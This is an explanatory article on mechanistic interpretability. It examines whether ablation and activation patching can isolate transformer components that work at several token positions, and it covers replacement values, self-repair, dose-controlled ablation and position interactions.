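# Can ablation isolate a neural network component that serves several positions at once?

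## What does it mean for one component to serve several positions?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, such as the words of a text or the squares of a divided image. Today's large language models are transformers, as are many image models. A transformer's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, come from training rather than from a programmer, and the result is hard to understand. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to understand it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this task to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

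In ablation, a researcher replaces the output of part of the network with an uninformative value, runs the model, and checks what it can no longer do. If the part had only one function, the lost ability indicates what that function was. But a transformer applies the same weights to every word of its input, so switching a part off entirely switches it off for all the words at once.

### Where the sharing comes from

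A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of fixed-size patches (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025, *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*). Each token or patch occupies one position in the input sequence.

The network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at every position. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token, and each layer adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information in different subspaces. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in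 its subspace unless a later layer actively deletes it. A language model turns the final stream at each position into a prediction of the next token.

Two sorts of machinery write to the stream. One is the MLP layer, also known as the feed-forward network. It multiplies the vector at a position by a matrix of weights, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

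In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, x has 512 numbers and the intermediate result has 2,048, each of which is a neuron. The network applies this function "to each position separately and identically". Each layer has its own W₁ and W₂, but all positions within a layer share them, and the calculation at one position uses nothing from the others. Identical vectors at all positions therefore give identical outputs, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) demonstrates in code.

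Attention heads do the other half of the work: they carry information from one position to another. A layer has several heads, which run in parallel and each add a result to the stream. For a head with value matrix V and output matrix O, the result at position i is

h(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · O V x(j)

Here x(j) is the residual stream at position j, and A(i, j) is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much position i draws on position j. The head computes A by comparing a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from position j, then scales the weights so that they sum to one. Most language models add a mask, described in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), that prevents positions from drawing on later ones.

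The matrices for queries, keys, values and outputs are the same at every position, and only the attention weights and the vectors change. Elhage and colleagues stress that A determines where the information comes from, while the product O V separately determines what the head takes from there and how it writes the result. A head that fetches the subject of a verb might therefore draw on "Alice" at one point in a text and on "Bob" at another, using the same matrices.

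Every transformer shares weights across positions by design. With separate weights for each position, a model could handle only inputs up to some fixed length, and it would have to learn what "Paris" means as the third word of a text and again as the thirtieth. *Attention Is All You Need* gives an equivalent description of the MLP layer as a convolution of width one, a filter that slides along the sequence and covers a single position at a time.

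### Components and sites

A component is a part of the network defined by its weights, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, or a neuron. A site is one component's activation at one position. A model with 144 attention heads has the same 144 heads for any input, but on a 20-token sentence those heads have 2,880 sites. Ablating a head overwrites its output at all 20 positions, while ablating one of its sites overwrites its output at only that position.

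The difference matters in practice because much automated research has worked at the level of components. This research often aims to find a circuit, which *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines as a minimal subgraph of the model's computation graph that carries out a specific task. Automatic methods usually pool a component's importance over all positions, so a head included in the circuit counts as relevant at every position.

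One prompt used by Haklay and colleagues is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. A head might do its useful work at the last position, where it brings in information about the starting year. The same head also runs at "war" and "lasted", where it may do something unrelated or nothing important. A circuit that doesn't distinguish between positions includes the head at all of them. Summing a head's effects across positions can also hide it. If the head raises the right answer's score by five points at one position and lowers it by five at another, the sum is zero and the head appears to have no effect. Haklay and colleagues report that such cancellation happens within single examples, so they treat a head at each token position as a separate node in the graph.

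### Three kinds of reuse

"Serving several positions" covers more than one situation, and a remedy for one can fail in another.

A component can apply the same weights at several positions. When a language model reads that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, one MLP layer processes "France" and, a few positions later, "Thailand". This reuse is part of the architecture. In principle, a researcher can target the component's activity at one position by intervening only there.

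The same feature can be present at several positions. A feature is a property that the network represents, usually as a direction or a small subspace of its activations. It can recur because several parts of the input have that property, as when a text has two colour words, or because attention has copied it from one position to another. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the information tying a person to a country is present both at the token that names the person and at the token right after it. An experimenter who overwrites this information only at the name leaves the other copy in place, may see little change, and could wrongly conclude that the name's position never mattered.

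The same component can also take part in several tasks. Feng and Steinhardt extracted vectors that mark such pairings in one artificial task and found that they also worked in others, which suggests that the tasks share the machinery that uses those vectors. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't show which heads or layers are involved. Limiting an ablation to one position doesn't solve this kind of sharing, since two tasks may need the same head at the same position, for instance at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

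The same attention head may run at every position, write the same feature at several of them, and do so for many tasks. A plain ablation of that head disturbs its output at every position and for all of those tasks.

### What "isolate" can mean

Researchers who claim to have isolated a component may be claiming any of three things, and the evidence they need differs a good deal.

The weakest claim is about location, namely that certain heads at certain positions matter for a given task. To call a set of parts a circuit is to make a claim of this kind, and it requires evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the parts inside the circuit and depends little on the parts outside.

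A stronger claim is that one can remove the part, or one of its jobs, without side effects. Locating the part does not guarantee this. A researcher might prove that a certain head matters for questions about Bob and still have no way to disable it for Bob without making the answers about Alice worse.

A successful intervention also usually falls well short of proving that only one explanation fits. Suppose an intervention removes the model's ability to say where Bob lives, and nothing else. The head may have carried the name of the country, or it may have carried a tag that a later head uses to find the country. Both accounts predict this loss of ability, so observing it doesn't show which is correct. Feng and Steinhardt are among the few who address this problem directly. They argue that their proposed mechanism is the only one consistent with two properties they tested, and they fairly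 call the argument informal.

### The binding problem

To separate what a component does for Alice from what it does for Bob, a researcher has to know what in the network belongs to each. Psychologists and neuroscientists encountered the same difficulty decades ago and named it the binding problem.

A system that registers the features present will register green, blue, square and circle when shown a green square and a blue circle. It will register the same four features for a blue square and a green circle. The list of features is complete and correct in both cases, but it does not indicate which colour goes with which shape.

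Frank Rosenblatt gave an early version of this problem in 1961, which von der Malsburg retells in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*. A visual system has four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere in view, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half, and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron should signal a square in the upper half, so its designer connects it to "square" and "upper". When a triangle appears above a square, all four neurons are active, so the output neuron fires even though the square is in the lower half.

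People make this mistake too when they have too little time to look. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system registers features such as colour and shape in parallel across the whole scene, and that attention then acts as the "glue" that joins the features at one location into an object. In one experiment, six people searched cards of 1 to 30 coloured letters. When the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so that only the combination of colour and shape distinguished it, search time rose steadily with the number of letters, consistent with a scan of about 60 milliseconds per letter. When a single feature distinguished the target (a blue letter, or an S), each additional letter added only about 3 milliseconds. According to the theory, features that attention has not joined can recombine into "illusory conjunctions",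 objects that were never there.

A year later, von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, traced the difficulties of conventional brain theory to its lack of a way to express relations between active cells, such as their standing for parts of the same object. He looked for the missing relation in timing, which led to the idea that cells that fire in synchrony belong together. Li and colleagues credit him with bringing the word "binding" into neuroscience from computer science, where binding a variable means giving it a value. Treisman (1996), in *The Binding Problem*, listed cells tuned to particular conjunctions, spatial attention and synchronized firing as candidates for how the brain binds features. The later psychology paper *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain* describes the question as unresolved after decades of research.

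Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the binding problem to machine learning. They wrote that binding in brains is a gap in our understanding, whereas in artificial networks it is a limitation of the networks themselves. Training fixes the weights, which largely determine how information flows, so the network cannot regroup its information to suit each new input. They divided the problem into three parts: separating the input into entities, keeping the entities distinct in the network's representation, and combining them to draw inferences.

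This was too pessimistic about transformers. Feng and Steinhardt found that sufficiently large language models use tags called binding IDs to mark which attribute goes with which entity. Li and colleagues could read from several vision models whether two patches belong to the same object, a relation they call IsSameObject. Greff and colleagues' classification of the possible solutions has held up better. A network can give each object its own slot, or it can keep one shared set of features and attach grouping information to them. They warned that shared features become ambiguous when two objects have the same feature, such as being red. The same ambiguity affects ablation, because deleting the shared "red" feature removes it from both objects.

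A position in a transformer is a place in the input and need not match an entity, even though positions somewhat resemble slots and Greff and colleagues count self-attention among the slot-based designs. An object in a photograph may cover dozens of patches, and no patch is labeled with the object it shows. In text, the pairing of entities with attributes changes from one prompt to the next while the weights stay fixed, which is why Feng and Steinhardt argue that binding must lie in the activations. A researcher who wants to ablate a head for Bob but not for Alice must therefore first find which positions concern Bob, and these include the token after his name.

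Even a correct list of positions may not be enough. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream at one token often has subspaces reserved for information about other tokens. If the stream at the last position holds information about both Alice and Bob, a researcher who wants to disturb only the information about one of them has to separate the two within the same vector.

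## What does an ablation or a patch measure?

A researcher who ablates a component must replace its activation with another value, because the later layers still take a vector as input. The damage therefore depends on the replacement as well as the activation removed, and researchers have not agreed on which replacement to use.

### What to put in place of an activation

Zero ablation overwrites the activation with zeros. It needs no data and works on any component, but zero is an arbitrary value. If a neuron's activation stays near 4 on every input, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never received in training, and that alone may make them malfunction.

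Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that this deletes only the information that varies across the set. If every prompt in the set is an English sentence that stops just before a name, the ablated component still transmits that the text is English and that a name comes next. Resample ablation instead uses the component's activation from a run on another input. This value is realistic, but it carries information about the other input.

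*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage that ablation can do. Suppose a head passes on the name "John", and a researcher replaces its activation with one from a sentence about Peter. The model loses "John", which Li and Janson call deletion. It also receives "Peter", which they call spoofing. The model may then answer "Peter" or, if other components still carry "John", produce something incoherent. A researcher who wants to know how much the head's information mattered needs only the effect of deletion.

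Their remedy, optimal ablation, is to search for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argminₐ E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over the inputs of the task. In practice, Li and Janson search for a* by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. Zero, mean and resample ablation also insert values that don't depend on the current input, so none of them can do less damage than a*, and any extra damage they do is spoofing.

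Li and Janson found that the excess is large on indirect object identification (IOI), a common task in this literature. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the language model GPT-2 Small should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, almost nine tenths of the damage that zero ablation typically does in this model comes from using zero as the replacement value. Li and Janson concede that even the best constant may convey some information, so optimal ablation reduces spoofing without eliminating it.

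### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching gives the researcher more control over what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the model's output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. A full search repeats this for every layer, head or position of interest.

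A patch can detect only what differs between the two prompts. If the source is an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure finds where the model represents the language. A component that determines that the answer should be a place behaves the same way on both landmark prompts, so patching it changes nothing, however essential it is.

The direction of the copy also affects what a patch measures. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activation was necessary. Denoising restores a clean activation in the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the clean activation was sufficient.

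Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that noising and denoising can give different results. In the first, component C produces the right answer only if both A and B are correct. Noising either one breaks the answer, so noising identifies both. Denoising only one doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still corrupted. In the second circuit, C needs only one of the two. Noising one has no effect because the other still supplies what C needs, but denoising either one restores the answer. A researcher who noises components one at a time will therefore miss both members of a redundant pair.

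Denoising has its own weakness, because it can miss earlier components that the answer depends on. In another imaginary circuit, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation fully restores the answer, because that activation already includes the effect of the head's copying. The head therefore seems irrelevant unless the researcher also tries noising. For the same reason, restoring the final residual stream always restores the answer but doesn't show which components produced it.

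### Total effects, direct effects and single paths

When a researcher patches a head, the output of every later component that reads from it can change too. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect as the change in the model's output when all these later changes are allowed to happen. The direct effect is the part that goes straight from the patched component to the output, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through other components.

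A researcher can often calculate the direct effect without any intervention. From the final residual stream the model computes a logit, a raw score, for each possible next token. If the final normalization stays fixed, this step is linear, so whatever a component has added to the stream makes its own separate contribution to the correct token's score:

direct effect of component i = w · cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the component's output at the position that predicts the next token, and w is the set of weights used to compute the correct token's score. A head that only influences where a later head attends can have a direct effect near zero but a large total effect.

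Path patching isolates one route between two components. To find out how much A influences B directly, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save A's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
3. Recompute the input to B: take the clean residual stream, subtract A's clean output and add A's corrupted output. Every other component keeps its clean input.
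4. Let B compute a new output from this input, continue the run from there, and measure how the answer changes.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that path patching can distinguish but ordinary patching can't. In the first, component A affects the answer only through component B. In the second, A writes the answer itself, and B reads A and strengthens or partly cancels its effect. Patching the whole of A gives the same result in both cases, but patching just the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

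### Necessary for one task, sufficient for two

A recent experiment on copying shows that necessity and sufficiency can differ greatly in a trained network. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained small two-layer transformers on strings of five symbols. Each prompt contains four labelled strings and one unlabelled string. The label is the string's first symbol under the copy-first rule and its last symbol under the copy-last rule, and the model has to infer the rule from the labelled examples. In one training schedule, the share of copy-last data started at 90% and fell gradually to half.

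Bruijns and colleagues then mean-ablated the whole attention block of the second layer. Accuracy fell to 2.06% on copy-first but stayed at 99.1% on copy-last, so one might conclude that the model doesn't use this block for copy-last.

Patching gave a different result. Corrupting each prompt by relabelling its four examples under the other rule cut accuracy on the original copy-last answers to 2.8%. Restoring the clean keys and values of the second layer's attention returned accuracy to its full clean level of 98.4%, even though the model could perform copy-last without that attention block.

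Bruijns and colleagues explain that the first layer's attention has already written the copy-last answer into the residual stream, where the second layer's MLP can read it. The second layer's attention could do the job but doesn't have to. Restoring the input to that MLP recovered 89.3% of the lost accuracy by itself, which fits a model with two partly redundant routes. (The routes vary between trained copies of the model: restoring the keys alone recovered 39% on average, with a standard deviation of 34 points.)

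Models trained on both tasks in equal proportion from the start had no such spare route. Only 22 out of 100 learned to generalize, and in those the same ablation cut accuracy to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last. Restoring the second layer's keys recovered more than 99% on both tasks, while restoring the MLP's input recovered almost nothing.

Whether the second layer's attention "serves" copy-last in the unevenly trained models therefore depends on the test, because it is sufficient for both tasks but necessary only for copy-first. Ablating it switches off copy-first without harming copy-last. To remove copy-last, a researcher has to disable both routes.

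### Six choices behind a single score

Researchers usually test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and reporting faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains. Miller and colleagues list six choices researchers make when computing such a score, and illustrate them with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 Small.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
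|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, sparse features | Heads |
| Type of component | A node (the whole output), an edge (one connection), a branch (one path from input to output) | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, random noise | Mean |
| Positions | All positions, or only specified ones | Specified ones |
| Direction | Destroy the clean signal, or restore it | Destroy |
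| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared each used a different combination, partly for practical reasons. Testing branches gives the most detail, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it often requires too much computation.

Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%, meaning that the circuit alone kept 87% of the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name. Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method one choice at a time. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. When they ablated edges at specified positions, which is closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ignoring the distinction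 between positions consistently lowered the score. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.

Results also varied widely around the average. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. So a circuit can match the model on average but match it poorly on many individual sentences.

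Miller and colleagues argue that more than one combination can be correct. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known algorithm, so the right answer was available. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of x's so far. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, so the connection belongs to the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection doesn't belong. Both results are correct, because zero ablation tests whether the model needs the position information, while resample ablation tests whether it needs anything from the connection that varies between inputs.

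### Self-repair

In all these experiments, the later layers can still respond to the damage, and their response often reduces it. The earliest known case comes from the IOI circuit, where some heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablated the name movers, other heads that had contributed little took over part of the copying. These heads are called "backup name movers".

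McGrath and colleagues found something similar at the level of whole layers, in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about the sport a named athlete plays. In one example, they ablated the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the leading answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

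McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so trains the network to work with parts missing. Dropout therefore can't explain the repair they saw. The repair is incomplete, at least on average. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the Hydra study for the estimate that compensation replaces about 70% of what the ablated part contributed, and add that the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice.

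Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work from narrow tasks to general text, and from whole layers to individual heads. They measured

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

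They found self-repair in several model families, but it was erratic, varying from token to token for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablating them.

Part of the cause is LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before the model converts it into an answer. A head whose output aligns with that of the other components makes the stream longer, so removing it shrinks the divisor and magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as only a rough indication.

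Rushing and Nanda call the other cause of self-repair anti-erasure. Suppose an early head adds x to a token's score, and a later neuron that reads from the head subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3x. A small number of neurons accounted for much of this effect on any one prompt, but the neurons differed between prompts. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

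They also warned that self-repair makes ablation unreliable as a measure of importance. If a head has a large direct effect but later components fully make up for its loss, it is unclear whether to call the head important. The problem is milder when the goal is only to find which heads belong in a circuit, because the important ones tend to stand out even after partial repair.

### Ablation as a dose

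Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, and that earlier researchers missed it because they did not control how much of a signal they removed.

Ahmad and colleagues mainly have models judge statements true or false. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. They measure the verdict margin, which is the gap between the logits for the correct and wrong verdicts. They identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounts for just over half of the verdict in each of four models, versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

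Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement in the prompt, and a′ its activation on the partner statement. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Overwriting the neuron with any value v then amounts to a dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal activation, and at λ = −1 it has the activation for the opposite verdict. Only λ = 0 makes the activation neutral between the two verdicts, which is what most people mean by removing a signal.

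These invented numbers illustrate where ordinary ablations set the neuron's activation. In one pair of statements, its activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m = 2. In another pair, the activations are 2.9 and 2.5, so m = 2.7. The mean over the whole dataset is 2.2.

| Statement | Δ | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, true | −2 | −2 | +0.2 |
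| First pair, false | +2 | +2 | −0.2 |
| Second pair, true | −0.4 | −13.5 | −2.5 |
| Second pair, false | +0.4 | +13.5 | +2.5 |

For the true statement of the first pair, zero ablation gives λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which overshoots the activation for "false". For the false statement, zero ablation makes the "false" signal twice as strong as normal. Neither run removes the signal. Mean ablation nearly removes it in the first pair, but the two activations in the second pair are so similar that a small distance between the mean and their midpoint produces a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found mean ablations with doses as large as 5.1 in their data.

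In resample ablation, if half of the donor statements are true and half are false, a donor from the same class leaves the signal roughly unchanged (a dose near +1) and a donor from the other class reverses it (a dose near −1). The average dose is therefore zero, although hardly any single run has a dose near zero.

Ahmad and colleagues could now set the dose themselves and watch how later components responded. They held the core at a given λ and replaced a later component's activation with the one it takes on the partner statement in a model with the matching dose. The margin lost by this replacement, E(λ), is the component's contribution to the verdict. A true standby would contribute nothing until the signal had weakened enough, and then switch on. A component that responds to the signal all the time would give a straight line:

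E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, *own*, is what the component contributes from sources other than the core. The slope, γ, measures how strongly the core's signal reaches the verdict through the component. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if its slope is positive.

One neuron in Gemma has own = −0.332 on true statements and γ = −0.727. The line puts its contribution at −1.06 in the intact model (λ = +1), −0.33 with the core's signal removed (λ = 0), and +0.40 with the signal reversed (λ = −1). The neuron works against the correct verdict in the intact model, and subtracts less from it when the core's signal is removed because there is less signal to oppose. In an ablation study, this change would look like the neuron compensating for the lost signal.

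Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). They describe these 68 as following the law, but their criterion tested only the slope, not whether the response was linear. Their predictions for held-out doses are better evidence of linearity. They fitted the line at λ = +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The held-out R² was between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

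This makes an abrupt switch implausible for these components. It doesn't show that the response is linear, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a gentle curve through the same three points predicted the held-back doses better than a straight line did. Whether the response is straight or slightly curved matters little for the argument about self-repair, because a smooth response already present in the intact model is enough.

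They repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, where other researchers had chosen the task and labelled the heads. Ten heads lie in layers after the two name movers they manipulated, so the intervention can reach them. Seven of the ten followed the law, this time with a check on straightness as well, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier researchers had labelled five of them as backup name movers. The strongest counterweight by far, with γ = −0.886, was a head already known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third head's curve straightened once the researchers also controlled the suppressing head, through which it had been receiving the signal.

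Rushing and Nanda's anti-erasure neurons fit this picture well, so in that sense the mechanism isn't new. Varying the dose can distinguish a standing response from a standby, which a single ablation can't do. LayerNorm explains at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues examined, whereas Rushing and Nanda estimated 30%. The two figures may be compatible, because Rushing and Nanda removed heads, which shortens the residual stream, while swapping a neuron between two natural activations may not shorten it at all.

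The claim to have found *the* explanation of self-repair goes beyond this evidence. The main experiments use one verdict task and read the answer at one position. Ahmad and colleagues tested only components whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsehood, so 52 to 16 is weak evidence about the ratio in the whole network. The law holds only for |λ| ≤ 1, and beyond that range the responses level off. In GPT-2 Small, leaving the undisturbed run out of the fit somewhat changes which heads qualify. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that a component with no role in the intact model might become active after an ablation, and their data do not rule this out. Their account has not been tested on the Hydra effect, in which an entire attention layer increased its contribution.

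### Reading a small ablation effect

A small ablation effect doesn't always mean that a component does little, though it has often been taken as evidence of that. A second route may do the same job, as with copy-last, or components that oppose the ablated one may push back less once it is gone. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds 0.5, but removing it causes a loss of only 0.2. The missing 0.3 may be opposition that was already present before the ablation. If so, the direct effect of 0.5 is a fair measure of what the head writes, and the total effect of 0.2 of what the model loses without it.

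The effect may also be small because the ablation hardly changed the signal, as happens when a resample ablation uses a donor of the same class. Averaging over many donors mixes such runs with full reversals. Before concluding that a component is unimportant, a researcher can compute λ for each prompt wherever matched pairs exist, and discard or separately report the runs where λ is far from zero. Comparing the direct and total effects, and adding a denoising run, helps reveal compensation and redundancy.

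When a component serves several positions, the dose is likely to differ between positions as well as between prompts. The midpoint and contrast of a head's activation at "Alice" may differ from those at "Bob". Writing the same replacement value to both could then nearly remove the signal at one name and reverse it at the other, even though the ablation looks uniform.

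## Can a component's roles be separated position by position?

A researcher who suspects that a head does different jobs at "Alice" and at "Bob" can ablate it at one name, then at the other, and then at both. Let E1, E2 and E12 be the resulting drops in the model's score. If the two sites contribute independently, ablating both costs as much as the two single ablations added together. The interaction is the departure from that sum:

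I = E12 − E1 − E2

These invented numbers describe three different heads. A negative drop means that the model does better without the site.

| What the head does | E1 | E2 | E12 | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the same information at both positions, and either copy is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Performs one step at each position, and the answer needs both steps | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Raises the right answer's score at one position and lowers it at the other | 5 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

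Ablating the head everywhere yields only E12. This is 4 for both the redundant copies and the two necessary steps, although those two heads work in opposite ways. It is 1 for the head with opposed contributions, but it would also be 4 if those contributions were 8 and −4. The kind of arrangement therefore can't be identified from the size of the loss.

Ablating one position at a time distinguishes the necessary steps from the opposed contributions, but it misses the redundant copies, where both drops are zero. Even all three measurements can't distinguish redundant copies from self-repair that makes up for the loss of one site but not of two, because both produce 0, 0, 4.

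It would be convenient to have a single number for each position. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a standard way to divide a joint result among those who contributed to it. The researcher ablates the positions in every possible order and averages the extra drop that each position adds. For two positions, the share of the first is

φ1 = ½ [E1 + (E12 − E2)]

The redundant copies get ½ (0 + 4) = 2 each, and the necessary steps get ½ (4 + 0) = 2 each. The shares always add up to the total, but they do so by giving half of the interaction to each position, which hides whether it was +4 or −4. Ablating a single site would do no harm in the first case and destroy the answer in the second, yet the Shapley values are identical. (The opposed contributions keep their values of 5 and −4, since they have no interaction to divide.)

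Testing every subset of positions quickly becomes impractical, because each added position doubles the number of subsets. Three positions need 7 ablations per head, ten need 1,023, and a 20-token sentence needs 1,048,575. Testing only single positions and pairs would reduce the number for the 20-token sentence to 210. But if the head writes the same information at three positions, ablating any two leaves the third copy intact, so these tests show no effect.

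### Interactions in trained models

Researchers have measured such interactions mostly between different components, but the arithmetic is the same for one head at different positions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines GPT-2 Small's name movers and their backups on the IOI task. Ablating the three main name movers together lowered the margin between the two names by 0.28, close to the 0.30 sum of their separate effects. Ablating all eleven main and backup heads lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the 0.67 sum of their separate effects. The effects of a random set of the same size were roughly additive. Testing only the three main heads would have shown almost no interaction and missed the redundancy, because the backup heads were outside the tested set.

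Other models show similar effects. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating a whole group of heads involved in copying repeated sequences did far more damage than expected from ablating its two parts separately. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports sizeable interactions between an attention head and an MLP layer in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

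Papers use the word "redundancy" for opposite results. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses it for a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, as with the redundant copies in the table above. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a model trained on data from biological cells, uses it for a joint effect smaller than the sum. Features with overlapping effects can produce that result, but so can two necessary steps. Going beyond pairs takes more ablations per group, and the same study covers all seven combinations for only eight triplets of features.

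Opposed contributions also occur in practice. In the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is the wrong answer. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traces how much each occurrence of "John" contributes to the score of "John" as an answer, summed over all paths from that token to the output. In all five Pythia models tested (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters), the first occurrence contributed more than the second, and in three of them the second occurrence's contribution was negative. This happens because certain heads detect the repeated name and suppress it. Adding the two contributions would partly cancel them and hide that the same word has different effects in the two positions.

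### How much pooling distorts a ranking

On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, Haklay and colleagues measured two ways that pooling effects over all positions could distort the ranking of edges (the connections between components).

One issue is that an edge's positive and negative effects at different positions can cancel. Researchers ranked the edges once by adding up absolute scores, which can't cancel, and once by adding the signed scores across positions and then taking the absolute value for each prompt. Any disagreement between the two rankings comes from effects that cancel within a single prompt.

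Haklay and colleagues call the other distortion overestimation. Suppose one edge has an effect of 2 at the first position and 0 at the second, while another has an effect of 1.5 at both. The second edge ranks higher by total effect, 3 to 2, although the first has the largest effect at a single position. To measure this distortion, they compared the ranking by total absolute score with a ranking by each edge's largest score at any position.

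The table gives the share of edges on which the two top lists disagree. The controls apply the same ranking method to different subsets of the prompts.

| Edges in the list | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

So pooling replaces about one in six of the edges a researcher would look at first, far more than chance variation between prompts does. The other five remain, which may explain why pooled searches have still found useful circuits. The term "overestimation" is also debatable, because an edge with small effects at many positions may matter more to the answer than an edge with one larger effect, and ranking by the maximum would then underestimate it. Cancellation is the clearer error, because an edge with large opposite effects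 at different positions can end up at the bottom of the list.

A compromise is to keep positions separate while building the circuit graph and pool them, by summing, only afterwards. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. A feature whose effects cancel across positions can then still enter the graph, whereas pooling first would have excluded it. The method also stores a map of where each feature was active, since the pooled graph no longer contains that information.

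### Scoring an edge at each position

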